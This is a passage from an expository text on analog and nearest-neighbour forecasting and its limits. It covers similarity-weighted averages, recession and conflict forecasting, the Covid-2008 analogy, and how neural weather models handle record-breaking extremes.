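The forecasters of lasers and exchange rates had hundreds or thousands of past states to search. Someone forecasting the cost of a project or the depth of a recession may have thirty separate cases, or only one that looks relevant. The analyst must also decide which features of each case to record, whereas a meteorologist can mostly use the values at the grid points of a weather map.

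### Axioms for a weighted average

People who sell a house know what other houses sold for, but no other house is quite like their own. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2006), in *Empirical Similarity*, use this example to introduce a general rule for predicting from cases. Let past case $i$ have the features $x_i$ and the outcome $y_i$. For a new case with the features $x$, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_i s(x_i, x)\, y_i}{\sum_i s(x_i, x)},$$

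where $s$ is a positive number that expresses how similar two cases are. This is a distance-weighted average of successors that uses the whole library. If $s$ is the same for every case, the prediction is the plain average of all past outcomes. If only identical cases count, it is the average outcome of those. The three economists point out that the date and place of a case may be among its features, in which case no two cases are ever identical and the second rule has nothing to average. Maxwell had made the same objection in 1873.

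The formula follows from four conditions on how a forecaster ranks the possible outcomes of a new case. Gilboa and Schmeidler had used the first three in earlier work on prediction from cases.

1. Given any collection of past cases, the forecaster can rank all possible outcomes from most to least plausible, without contradictions.
2. If one collection makes outcome $a$ more plausible than $b$, and a second collection does too, then so do the two combined.
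3. No collection carries infinite weight. Enough repetitions of the cases that favor $a$ will eventually outweigh any others that favor $b$.
4. If all the past cases have the same features, the forecaster ranks outcomes by how close they are to the plain average.

A forecaster meets all four conditions if and only if there is a positive similarity function $s$ for which the forecaster always ranks outcomes by their closeness to the similarity-weighted average. This function is unique up to a constant factor, which cancels out of the formula. Anyone who accepts the conditions is therefore committed to the formula but can choose any measure of similarity.

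The second condition is the most open to dispute. Suppose five past cases have the feature values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with outcomes equal to those values, and the new case has the value 6. Each past case on its own makes 5 a more plausible outcome than 6, but together the five cases form a straight line that points to 6. Gilboa and colleagues use this example and conclude that their formula, which never predicts outside the range of past outcomes, cannot recognize trends. They recommend it for someone who adds up evidence without a theory of where the evidence came from.

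### Estimating the weights

The conditions do not specify where the similarity function comes from, a question that Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) also raise. Gilboa and colleagues propose estimating it from the library and call the result the *empirical similarity*. They set $s = e^{-d}$, where $d$ is a weighted Euclidean distance with an unknown weight $w_j$ for each feature. They then predict each past case from the cases before it and choose the weights that make these predictions most accurate. If the errors are normally distributed, the best weights minimize the sum of squared errors. A weight near zero suggests that the feature does not affect the outcome, and a statistical test can check this. Lieberman (2010), in *Asymptotic Theory for Empirical Similarity Models*, proved that the estimates approach the true weights as the number of cases grows, provided that the formula generated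 the outcomes.

Take four invented software projects, in order of date.

| Project | Size, in tens of screens | Programmers new to the language | Effort, in person-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 30 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 24 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 36 |

A new project has 40 screens and one programmer who is new to the language, so its features are (4, 1). With a weight of 1 on each feature, the distances to A, B, C and D are 2, 1, 2 and 3.16. The similarities are 0.135, 0.368, 0.135 and 0.042, and the prediction is

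$$\frac{0.135 \times 30 + 0.368 \times 12 + 0.135 \times 24 + 0.042 \times 36}{0.135 + 0.368 + 0.135 + 0.042} \approx 19.5 \text{ person-months}.$$

Changing the weight on new programmers, with the weight on size still at 1, changes the prediction considerably.

| Weight on new programmers | Prediction for the new project | Sum of squared errors for C and D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.2 | 130 |
| 1 | 19.5 | 75 |
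| 4 | 15.8 | 116 |

Equal weights are the best of these three choices, but the evidence for them is weak because only projects C and D help to choose between the weights. Project A has no predecessor, and the prediction for B is A's 30 months whatever the weights. Project D also took longer than any project before it, so no choice of weights could have predicted its 36 months.

### Software projects

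In *Estimating Software Project Effort Using Analogies*, Shepperd and Schofield (1997) tested analogy with fixed feature weights on real projects. They described each project by features such as the number of interfaces, put all features on a common scale, found the nearest completed projects by Euclidean distance, and based the estimate on the effort those had taken. Analogy had a lower average percentage error than regression on each of nine industrial data sets, which covered 275 projects in all. They concluded more cautiously that managers could at least use analogies to complement other estimates.

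The data sets averaged only about 31 projects. By the library formula, that is enough to expect a match within a tenth of the range on one feature, but not on two, so the analyst must leave most features out. Ten recorded features give 1,023 possible combinations to match on, and with only 31 projects, some will predict well by luck.

Percentage errors also complicate the comparison because they favor methods that tend to guess low. If a project takes 100 person-months, an estimate of 50 is off by 50 percent and an estimate of 200 is off by 100 percent, although both are wrong by a factor of two.

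Other researchers did not consistently reproduce analogy's advantage. In 2005, Carolyn Mair and Martin Shepperd reviewed 20 studies that compared analogy with regression and found about as much evidence against analogy as for it. Shepperd's 2025 retrospective, *Estimating software project effort using analogies*, credits the original study with testing on projects outside the sample and with sharing data and tools. He wants such studies to give confidence intervals and to report how much results vary as well as the typical result. In a data set of 31 projects, one or two unusual ones can change which method performs better.

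A forecast based only on the nearest project also carries over the effects of chance on that project. Suppose projects of a given size usually take 30 person-months and the nearest one took 18. If half the variation among such projects is due to chance, a better estimate for the next one is 24, halfway between the two figures. Averaging several neighbors makes part of this correction.

### Investments and films

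In business, analysts often rely on cases they remember themselves. The consulting firm McKinsey observes that people often look at comparable cases only after forming an impression, and that their forecasts can then be too optimistic. The alternative is the *outside view*, in which the forecaster first collects a class of similar past cases and starts from their results.

In a study of private-equity investments, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer's *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (2012) found that the outside view did better than a few analogies the decision maker already knew. One would expect this if the familiar cases are a biased sample, for example because people remember the deals that went unusually well.

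In their second study, Lovallo and colleagues forecast film revenue. A reference-class forecast gives every film in the class the same weight, so the analyst decides only which films to include. The researchers' method, *similarity-based forecasting*, gives more weight to films that are more like the new one. It predicted revenue better than regression models did, which supports weighting cases by similarity. But the weights came from people's judgments of similarity, so the result does not show that a formula would find the same weights from a film's recorded features.

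### Matching the shape of a war

Thomas Chadefaux, a political scientist at Trinity College Dublin, avoids most decisions about which features to match by using only the monthly number of deaths in a conflict. He compares whole sequences of these numbers. In *A shape-based approach to conflict forecasting* (Chadefaux, 2021), he criticizes earlier research for matching cases on the values of separate variables, which makes it hard to recognize a sequence such as an escalation.

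Two wars may escalate in the same way at different speeds and on different scales. Suppose one conflict causes 10, 10, 50 and 90 deaths in successive months, and another causes 100, 500, 900 and 900. Dividing each series by its highest value removes the difference in scale and leaves (0.11, 0.11, 0.56, 1) and (0.11, 0.56, 1, 1). Compared month by month, the two still differ by a total of 0.89, because the second war escalated a month earlier. *Dynamic time warping* lets one month in a series match several consecutive months in the other, and finds the alignment with the smallest total difference. Here the total falls to zero when the first two months of the first war are matched to the first month of the second, and the last month of the first war to the last two of the second.

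Ignoring differences in speed and scale makes a small library of past conflicts more useful, since one escalation can match a slower or smaller one. But if large wars end differently from small ones, the algorithm will pair conflicts that have different outcomes.

Chadefaux found that the method forecast monthly deaths from conflicts involving a state with a lower mean squared error than a forecasting competition's benchmark. A few months of extreme violence can dominate this measure because squaring weights large misses heavily.

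He later developed the approach with Thomas Schincariol and Hannah Frank into a model called ShapeFinder. *The Geometry of Instability*, a doctoral thesis on the model, adds a second distance, the *earth mover's distance*. This distance treats each sequence as a row of piles of earth and measures how much earth one would have to move, and how far, to turn one row into the other. The model gives several scenarios with probabilities and lists the historical cases behind them, so an analyst can reject a match that makes no sense. A public version of the model uses only sequences within a maximum distance, so a country may have no match.

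According to the thesis, ShapeFinder forecast both conflict deaths and migration flows better than standard statistical methods and neural networks. Versions that used only past deaths to forecast conflict deaths beat models with hundreds of variables. In the migration forecasts, extra variables added little unless the model used them dynamically.

However, a model with hundreds of variables is not necessarily hard to beat. Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025) report that simple autoregressive models, which predict future violence only from its recent past, match or outperform more complex ones across several countries. Variables that describe a country's structure often add little or make forecasts worse. Much of ShapeFinder's success may therefore come from its use of recent deaths, which autoregressive models also use. A fair test of shape matching would measure how much accuracy it adds to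 an autoregressive forecast.

### Recessions

Economists at the Federal Reserve Board and Boston College made this kind of comparison for the American economy. Guerrón-Quintana and Zhong (2017), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting in Times of Crises*, started with a standard linear forecast, which predicts each month from earlier months and earlier forecast errors. They then looked for past stretches that resembled the most recent one and added the average error that the linear forecast had made right after them:

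$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = \hat{y}^{\text{linear}}_{t+1} + \frac{1}{m}\left(e_1 + \dots + e_m\right).$$

Here $e_i$ is the actual value minus the linear forecast in the month after the $i$-th closest match. Suppose the linear model predicts a loss of 200,000 jobs, and its forecasts after the three closest matches were too high by 50,000, 100,000 and 150,000. The corrected forecast is a loss of 300,000. Unlike the similarity-weighted average of outcomes, this method can predict a month worse than any in the library, because it applies past errors to the linear forecast.

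The study used 13 monthly series from January 1959 to May 2015 and tested forecasts from 1990 onward. Each forecast used the number of matches and the stretch length that had worked best up to that month. The study measured the distance between stretches in two ways, using either the values themselves or the values after subtracting each stretch's average.

| Method, one month ahead | Series on which it beat the linear forecast | Improvement significant at the 5% level |
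|---|---|---|
| Matching on values | 10 of 13 | 4 |
| Matching on departures from the local average | 13 of 13 | 4 |

The largest gains came in the recession of 2007–2009, especially for employment, industrial production and personal income. For production and inflation, the best matches were mostly from the recessions of the early 1980s, with a few from 1975. Employment then fell by up to about 900,000 in a month. The corrected forecasts were still too optimistic, but less so than the linear ones.

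The method fails when past cases show no consistent pattern, as with average hourly earnings adjusted for inflation. These grew weakly in the recessions of the mid-1970s and early 1990s, fluctuated wildly in the early 1980s, and rose sharply in late 2008 because inflation had collapsed. Matching on values predicted them less accurately than the linear forecast did.

Zimic (2017), in his *Discussion* of the paper, notes that the economy is in recession only about 10 percent of the time. The United States had seven recessions between 1959 and the crisis of 2007, lasting about 75 months in all. Adjacent months of the same recession are not independent cases, so a forecaster looking for past matches to the crisis effectively had closer to seven cases than 75.

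In some forecasts, the best match came from just before the present rather than from an old crisis. When Guerrón-Quintana and Zhong chose matches by the movement of house prices to predict unemployment, the nearest neighbor of January 2008 was December 2007. Such a recent match has some use because it corrects the new forecast by the latest forecast error, but it does not draw on earlier recessions. The second and third matches came from the recessions of the 1980s and 1990s.

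The 2017 results also relied on revised figures, which forecasters in 2008 did not have. In the published version, Guerrón-Quintana and Zhong (2023) tested the method on 1999 to 2015 using the data available at the time. It still outperformed the competing methods, particularly in the 2007–2009 recession.

### Borrowing from 2008 to forecast Covid

When the Covid pandemic closed much of the economy in March 2020, the nearest recent crisis was the one in 2008. Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanovic (2020), in *Forecasting the Covid-19 Recession and Recovery*, asked whether using it as an analog could improve forecasts. They used data available at the end of April 2020 and 11 models that predict quarterly gross domestic product (GDP) from monthly indicators.

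Without adjustment, most of the models that used industrial production estimated American GDP had shrunk at an annual rate of 1.5 percent in the first quarter. The first official figure was a 4.8 percent decline. None of the models that used employment showed a decline. Industrial production had fallen by more than 5 percent in March, but employment by only 0.5 percent.

The economists applied their 2020 forecasting models to the period from the third quarter of 2008 to the second quarter of 2013, recorded the errors, and corrected the 2020 forecasts by similar amounts, rather than copying the path of GDP from 2008. The models had generally underestimated the depth of the financial crisis and overestimated the speed of the recovery. The economists also tried estimating the models only on data from that crisis and its aftermath, but adding the old errors seemed to work best.

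Forecasters who used the 2008 financial crisis as an analog for the 2020 pandemic knew that the match was imperfect. The two crises had different causes, and the pandemic hit services harder. Financial conditions were better in 2020, and governments and central banks responded faster and more strongly. But both crises brought very large shocks and a jump in uncertainty, and interest rates were near zero both times. No other shock in recent decades was as close in size to the pandemic.

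The corrected estimates for the first quarter of 2020 were closer to the official figure. For the following years, the correction lowered every forecast, implying a much slower recovery and lasting damage to growth. GDP fell at an annual rate of roughly 30 percent in the second quarter of 2020, several times faster than in the worst quarter of 2008, but then rebounded almost as quickly and passed its pre-pandemic level in the first half of 2021. Nearly all the uncorrected models based on industrial production had predicted a return to that level during 2021, so the correction moved the recovery forecasts in the wrong direction. The uncorrected models were only partly right, because they missed both the collapse and the rebound.

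The 2008 crisis resembled 2020 in the size of the shock, which helped in forecasting the first quarter. It differed in the cause and in the policy response, which probably mattered more for the recovery. A distance measure based on size and uncertainty leaves out these differences. There was also no obviously better analog. Foroni and colleagues cite research on earlier health crises in which output was still below its pre-crisis level up to five years later.

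With more cases, they could have tested the correction before relying on it. They write that they could not evaluate it on the financial crisis because it had no comparable predecessor. The only candidate was the Great Depression, and the economy of the 1930s was too different. They warn that correcting a forecast that needs no correction increases its error. For business investment, the average uncorrected estimate based on industrial production was a fall of 8.2 percent, which was already almost exactly right. The correction made the later forecasts of business investment more pessimistic too.

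### Other forecasts as weighted past outcomes

A forecaster who uses regression or machine learning instead of analogs is still combining past cases. Philippe Goulet Coulombe, Maximilian Göbel and Karin Klieber showed in *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts* (2024) that one can rewrite the forecasts of many such models as weighted sums of past outcomes:

$$\hat{y} = w_1 y_1 + w_2 y_2 + \dots + w_n y_n.$$

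For linear regression, the algebra is the same as for a constructed analog. With one feature, the weight on case $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x - \bar{x})(x_i - \bar{x})}{\sum_j (x_j - \bar{x})^2}.$$

For the five cases on a straight line, with the new case at 6, the weights are −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. They add up to 1, and the forecast is

$$-0.4 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 5 = 6.$$

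Regression continues the trend by giving negative weights to the cases farthest from the new one. The similarity-weighted average uses only positive weights, so its forecast stays below 5.

A *random forest*, a popular machine-learning method, averages many decision trees. Each tree groups past cases by their features and predicts the average outcome of the group that the new case falls into. The forest's forecast is therefore a weighted average of past outcomes, in which a case's weight depends on how often the trees group it with the new one. These weights are never negative, so an ordinary forest, like the similarity-weighted average, cannot forecast a fall larger than the largest in its training data, even in an unprecedented collapse. In *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?*, Marcellino, Stevanovic and Goulet Coulombe point out that ordinary trees and forests cannot extrapolate,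 while versions with a linear component can.

Rewriting a forecast this way shows an economist which episodes it depends on. If most of the weight in a recession forecast falls on 2008, the economist can ask whether 2008 is a good analog. If the model spreads its weight evenly over sixty years, it barely distinguishes the present from any other time. An economist can use the weights to see which periods the model treats as similar to the present, but not to tell whether that similarity will last.

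### People who know the precedents

What people remember of similar situations can change what they do next, whereas the atmosphere develops in the same way whether or not anyone remembers a similar day. Gilboa and colleagues suggest that, through memory, a distant period can influence the present without affecting the years in between. When people form expectations about inflation, for example, an old episode that resembles the present may influence them more than last year does.

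Analogies can be more accurate when the people whose behavior is being forecast also use them. If buyers and sellers all value a house by comparing it with similar houses, its price will be close to the similarity-weighted average of those houses' prices. Gilboa and colleagues use this argument to justify estimating the similarity function from market prices. They think it applies less to inflation and stock-market crashes, which expectations only partly determine.

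An analogy can also fail because people remember the earlier case. A central bank that regrets a slow response to one crisis may act quickly in the next, and a government that has studied how a past war escalated may make concessions that its predecessor refused. People are more likely to try to avoid the outcome of a precedent when it is well known. Foroni and colleagues suggest that quick action by the monetary authority may explain why financial conditions deteriorated less in 2020 than in 2008.

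The forecaster can allow for some of this by adding the date to the features, as Gilboa and colleagues propose, so that older cases count for less. A set of thousands of cases will usually still have many recent ones to draw on, but when the only cases are the eight recessions from 1959 to 2009, most of the weight can fall on the latest one, and the forecast for 2020 then again depends mainly on 2008.

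## When the system has changed or the event has no precedent

Economists forecasting the pandemic recession used forecast errors from 2008, the closest match in their records. Many people called that recession unprecedented, but the word can mean several things, and what a forecaster can still do depends on which one applies.

A state can be rare even though the system works as it always has. A town with a hundred years of flood records may suffer a flood that comes once in 300 years. A record three or four times as long would probably contain a similar flood, and a simulation of the river might produce one.

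A familiar state can also lead to a new outcome because the system's rules have changed. A new dam on a river, for example, changes the water level that the same rainfall upstream produces in the town. A system is *stationary* if its rules and statistics stay the same over time, which is no longer true of this river. Extending the library to years before the dam then only adds cases with the wrong successors.

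The present may also differ from the past in something the library never recorded. Economic statistics from before 2020 do not show whether a government had ordered shops to close, since governments hardly ever did. Adding that variable in 2020 would not have helped, because it had the same value in nearly every past case and economists could not have estimated its effect.

Which of these problems a forecaster faces can depend on how they describe the system. The dam counts as a change in the rules only because the library doesn't record whether a river has a dam. If the library covered many rivers, with and without dams, the dam would be a new value of a known variable, and the forecaster could look for analogs among rivers that already had one. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) makes a related distinction between rare weather and the climate's response to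 influences outside the observed range.

### Why an average cannot exceed the record

Most nearest-neighbor forecasts are averages of past outcomes $y_i$ with weights $w_i$ that are never negative and add up to 1. If $y_{\max}$ is the largest past outcome, then

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i w_i y_i \;\le\; \sum_i w_i\, y_{\max} = y_{\max}.$$

The same argument with the smallest outcome gives a lower limit. The forecast equals the record high only if all the weight falls on cases that reached it, so in practice the forecast is usually well below the record. Both limits hold no matter how large the library is or how well the distance measure is chosen. Constructed analogs and regression can forecast beyond them because they can use negative weights.

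Probability forecasts have the same limit. If no past successor exceeded 40 degrees, the forecast probability of exceeding 40 degrees is zero. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) rejected climatology as a baseline for record-breaking weather for this reason.

In a stationary system, a forecast that gives a new heat record zero probability is too low by a known amount. Each of $n + 1$ independent years is equally likely to be the hottest, so the chance that next year is hotter than the previous $n$ is $1/(n+1)$, or 2.3 percent after 43 years. The error is larger in a warming climate. Van Velthoven and colleagues cite research showing that heat records over land are now broken several times as often as they would be in a stable climate.

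### Two ways past the limit

One remedy is to match departures from a trend instead of the values themselves. In an invented example, a town records its highest temperature in each of seven years, and the best-fitting straight line rises by half a degree a year.

| Year | Hottest day (°C) | Trend | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.5 | 30.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 32.0 | 31.0 | +1.0 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 31.5 | −0.5 |
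| 4 | 31.0 | 32.0 | −1.0 |
| 5 | 32.0 | 32.5 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 34.0 | 33.0 | +1.0 |
| 7 | 33.5 | 33.5 | 0 |

If we match values and leave out year 6 because it lies just before the present, the nearest neighbors of year 7 are years 2 and 5. The years that followed them had temperatures of 31 and 34 degrees, so the forecast for year 8 is their average, 32.5. If we match departures from the trend, the nearest neighbor is year 1, and the departure that followed it was +1. The trend for year 8 is 34 degrees, so adding that departure gives a forecast of 35, a degree above the record.

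This forecast assumes that the trend will continue and that departures from it behave the same way at every temperature. If the warming stopped after year 7, the forecast would be half a degree too high. Seven readings are also too few to estimate a trend precisely. Even if the departures are independent, the trend value for year 8 has a standard error of about 0.7 degrees.

Local linear regression can also forecast values beyond the record, by continuing the slope of the nearest cases. Suppose a river gauge has never read more than 6 meters. A day after readings of 4, 5 and 6 meters, the water in the town downstream stood at 3, 4.5 and 6 meters. Today the gauge reads 8 meters. The straight line through the three cases gives a forecast of 9 meters for the town, while an average of them could not exceed 6.

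The regression assumes that the slope within the library's range continues beyond it. If the river overflows its banks at 7 meters and spreads over the fields, the level in the town may stay near 7, and the three past cases include no example of this. Errors in the data also affect the forecast more as the reading moves farther from the past cases. If each past level in the town is uncertain by 0.2 meters, the forecast is uncertain by about 0.12 meters for a reading of 5 meters and by about 0.44 meters for a reading of 8.

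### The same winds in a warmer climate

Warming affects weather analogs in two ways. It makes matches harder to find, and it gives good matches the wrong outcomes.

Because air expands as it warms, one degree of warming throughout the lower half of the atmosphere raises the 500-hectopascal surface by about 20 meters. Van den Dool's regional analogs had to lie within about 40 meters of the target to beat persistence, so one degree of warming would use up half that tolerance. The winds could still be the same, because they depend on the slope of the surface rather than its height. Forecasters can restore the match by subtracting each map's average height or the long-term trend.

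The temperatures that go with a weather map are harder to correct. In the winter of 2009–10, unusually persistent winds brought several cold spells to northern and western Europe. Julien Cattiaux and colleagues searched earlier winters for days with similar circulation, and those days had been much colder. They concluded that long-term warming had made the cold spells milder.

To correct an analog for warming, a forecaster has to know how warming affects the outcome being forecast. For temperature, the forecaster can add the warming since the analog's date. For rainfall, a percentage increase is more likely to be right than a fixed number of millimeters, because air can hold about 7 percent more water vapor for each degree Celsius of warming.

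### Climates with no present match

Ecologists use a spatial version of analog forecasting. To predict which plants will grow somewhere in 2100, they look for a place that already has the climate expected there. To check whether such places exist, Williams, Jackson and Kutzbach (2007), in *Projected distributions of novel and disappearing climates by 2100 AD*, measured how much each projected climate differs from the most similar present one in summer and winter temperature and rainfall. Under high emissions, 12 to 39 percent of the land surface would have a climate with no close match anywhere on Earth today, compared with 4 to 20 percent under low emissions.

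The new climates appeared mainly in the tropics and subtropics. Forecasters can use southern Europe as an analog for a warmer Paris, but they have no hotter place to use as an analog for the hottest places on Earth.

A longer library leaves fewer situations without a match. In 2018, Kevin Burke and colleagues compared projected climates with simulations of periods up to about 50 million years ago. Under very high emissions, only 8.7 percent of the globe had a projected climate unlike any in the comparison. But the plants and animals of 50 million years ago were different, so a close climate match from that time is weak evidence of which species will live in a place.

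Climates with no modern match have produced unfamiliar ecological communities before. *Novel climates, no-analog communities, and ecological surprises* describes plant communities in North America near the end of the last ice age that were unlike any found today and grew in climates with larger seasonal temperature swings than any modern match. Roberts and Hamann (2012) report that researchers have questioned whether models fitted to present-day correlations between climate and life can predict how life will respond to such conditions.

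### Storms stronger than any in training

Neural weather models are trained on a few decades of past weather, usually from the ERA5 *reanalysis*, a reconstruction that combines observations with a physical model. They learn a function that predicts the state of the atmosphere several hours ahead from its current state. Their output is not an average of past outcomes, so the limit proved above does not apply, and only tests can show whether they predict storms stronger than any in their training data.

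In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed from the training data of the network FourCastNet every state in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This excluded nearly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. They then had the network forecast 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hectopascals. For comparison, they trained other versions on all the data, or on data with the same number of states removed at random but the strong storms kept.

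Both comparison versions forecast the Category 5 storms fairly well. In forecasts from the version trained without strong storms, the storms intensified until their pressure neared 988 hectopascals, then intensified much more slowly, and the pressure barely fell below 980. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in the training data, the network weakened it. This version forecast ordinary weather as well as the others did, so standard accuracy scores would not have revealed the problem.

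The network's training data included pressures that low outside the tropics, but these did not help. Mid-latitude storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released by condensing water vapor. A forecaster who matched storms on central pressure alone would have chosen the wrong analogs.

Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. Sun and colleagues trained two more versions of FourCastNet, one without strong storms from the North Atlantic and one without those from the western Pacific. Each did much better in its missing basin than the version trained without strong tropical cyclones from anywhere. For 3 of 13 western Pacific storms, the version without that basin's strong storms did about as well as the fully trained one. They tested only FourCastNet, partly because newer networks take much more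 computing to train, and those networks may behave differently.

Newer networks do seem to apply what they learned from other regions. In April 2024 a storm brought about 60 millimeters of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai, where the highest amount in the training data was 33. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that the networks GraphCast and AIFS both forecast more than 50 millimeters five days ahead. Similar storms had brought at least as much rain to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere.

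To test whether GraphCast had learned from those storms, the researchers trained it further on altered data. They capped the rain from similar storms elsewhere at 30 millimeters and left Dubai's own history unchanged. The forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 millimeters, although the network still predicted the winds and pressures. This is good evidence that storms elsewhere shaped the forecast. But the altered data also paired conditions that should bring heavy rain with false, low totals, so the test did more than withhold strong examples.

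A model can underpredict an extreme event even when its training data includes a stronger one. GraphCast forecast only 30 to 60 millimeters of precipitation for five storms that brought 90 to 100, although its training data included a similar storm with 126. The researchers attribute part of this shortfall to smoothing, which occurs because neural networks learn large-scale patterns more easily than small-scale ones.

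*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) offers some evidence that a network can go beyond its training data. The researchers withheld from training the 96 storm records with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. Starting from each storm's initial rainfall, their generative model produced 32 versions of the storm, many outside the range of the training data. But the researchers set the model to produce an extreme storm, and a forecaster doesn't know in advance that one is coming.

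### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, made a larger comparison using real records instead of withheld storms. They counted about 249,000 cases in 2020 in which temperature or wind at a point on land broke its record for that month. They then compared three neural networks with HRES, the high-resolution physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The networks mostly did better across all days, but HRES did better on the records at almost every lead time. The networks' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the old record.

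Critics replied that even a perfect forecast would show this pattern. The networks had learned to minimize squared error, so they predicted the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is normally distributed with a mean of 38 degrees and a standard deviation of 2, and the record is 40. The best forecast is then 38. On days that break the record, the temperature averages 41.1, so this forecast is on average 3.1 degrees too low. On days above 42 degrees, it is 4.7 too low. Choosing cases by their outcome therefore produces an error that grows with the temperature, even if nothing limits how high the networks can forecast.

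Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by also comparing HRES with GraphCast on cases where both forecasts predicted a record, and HRES still had smaller errors. But they usually judged each model against its own reference data, ERA5 for the networks and the European Centre's analysis for HRES. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison on a coarser grid, judging all models against the same reference, either ERA5 or the Centre's analysis. For temperature records, the networks had smaller errors against ERA5, while HRES had smaller errors against the Centre's analysis. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors against both.

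Newer networks produce many possible outcomes instead of one average, which allows a fairer test. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these networks with the European Centre's physical ensemble, a set of 50 simulations, for 2022. In forecasts three days ahead, the networks' Brier scores for record heat were 21 and 24 percent better than the ensemble's.

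| Reference data | Records above every forecast in the physical ensemble | Records above every forecast in a neural ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| The European Centre's analysis | 39–45% | 9–21% |
| Weather stations | 62–63% | 50–52% |

These cases, too, were selected for turning out hot, so some misses are inevitable. But the physical ensemble missed more records than the networks under both references, so relying on physical equations did not guarantee better forecasts of unprecedented heat. The networks also did better in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), where their forecasts contained more information about record-breaking events after the researchers recalibrated every forecast in the same way.

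The evidence is less clear for the most extreme cases. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four neural ensembles at thresholds increasingly far beyond the old records. For heat two days ahead, the networks' advantage over the physical ensemble grew from 18–34 percent at the record to 55–62 percent at two standard deviations beyond it, but only 28 observed cases exceeded that higher threshold. Much of the advantage came from giving low probabilities to extreme heat that never arrived, whereas the physical ensemble predicted such heat about eight times too often. On the 28 observed cases, one of the best-scoring networks did 18 percent worse than the physical ensemble.

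These results are compatible with FourCastNet's failure on withheld cyclones. A heat record in one town may be ordinary weather in another, so a network trained on the whole globe can have many precedents for it. Two neural ensembles in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) had larger advantages over the physical ensemble near tropical cyclones than over the globe as a whole, but they too had precedents, because their training data still included strong cyclones. The 2026 tests show that networks can forecast many local records, but the tests provide little evidence about storms stronger than any similar storm on Earth since 1979.

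### What equations can and cannot carry over

Suppose someone has dropped a ball from many heights up to 10 meters and recorded its speed on landing. Without air resistance, the speed is $\sqrt{2gh}$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $h$ the height. The fastest recorded landing is 14 meters per second, and no average of the records can exceed that. The equation gives 44 meters per second for a drop from 100 meters, which nobody has tried. The equation applies to the higher drop because gravity is the same there as in the recorded drops.

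A physical weather model similarly applies the same laws of motion and heat at every point, so it can produce a record storm from an unusual combination of ordinary processes. Ning Lin and Kerry Emanuel call such events *gray swans*. *Assessing Catastrophes—Dragon‐Kings, Black, and Gray Swans—for Science‐Policy* explains that forecasters would not predict them from history alone, but may do so by combining history with physical knowledge.

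Equations fail when they omit something that matters only outside the familiar range. If air resistance keeps a dropped ball from falling faster than 30 meters per second, it reduces the landing speed by 5 percent after a 10-meter drop but by 36 percent after a 100-meter drop. An experimenter might overlook air resistance in the short drops and then predict a speed of 44 meters per second for the long one instead of 28. Weather models can fail in the same way because they rely on approximate formulas, tuned to past weather, for clouds, turbulence and other processes smaller than a grid cell. Wessel and colleagues note that physical models have well-known difficulties with the still air near the ground at night.

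Physical models have a clearer advantage when the rules change in a known way. A climate scientist can raise the carbon dioxide in a model's equations beyond any observed level and calculate the response, while a network trained on past weather has no examples of such levels. Forecasts for 2020 or 2022 barely test this difference, because the climate had warmed only slightly since the training period. Neural models also still depend on physical models, which supply their training data and, in most cases, the starting state for each forecast, according to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*.

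### Distance as a warning

A nearest-neighbor forecaster can at least measure how unfamiliar the present state is. For each state in the library, the forecaster finds the distance to the nearest other state, leaving out those close in time. If the present state is farther from its nearest neighbor than 99 percent of the library states are from theirs, the forecaster treats the match as unreliable. In an unchanged system, this gives a false alarm about once in a hundred forecasts.

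Measuring the distance between present and past situations can reveal unusual combinations of variables that checking each variable separately would miss. Before the Dubai storm, the northward wind and the humidity were each within their local historical range, but together they carried more moisture north than at any other time on record.

Checking each variable separately also raises too many alarms when there are many variables. With 1,000 past states and 1,000 independent variables, the chance that a new state stays within the old range on all of them is

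$$\left(\frac{999}{1001}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.14.$$

So 86 percent of new states would break some record even though nothing about the system had changed.

An ordinary situation can still develop into an extreme event. Some of the cyclone forecasts by Sun and colleagues started while the storm was still weak enough to resemble storms in the training data. A distance check on storm strength would have found nothing unusual then, yet the network failed to predict the Category 5 storm.

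Distance cannot detect a change in how the system behaves, because it is calculated from the present state and past states, not from what followed them. On the day after engineers close a dam, the rainfall and river level may exactly match those of an earlier day. The distance would be zero, but the forecast would be wrong because the dam has changed how the river responds to rain.

A forecaster who knows what has changed can add it to the state, so that a large distance shows that the past cases are poor matches. But this warning can be lost if the weights are learned from past forecast errors. A variable that hardly varied in the library did nothing to improve past forecasts, so those errors provide no basis for giving it weight.

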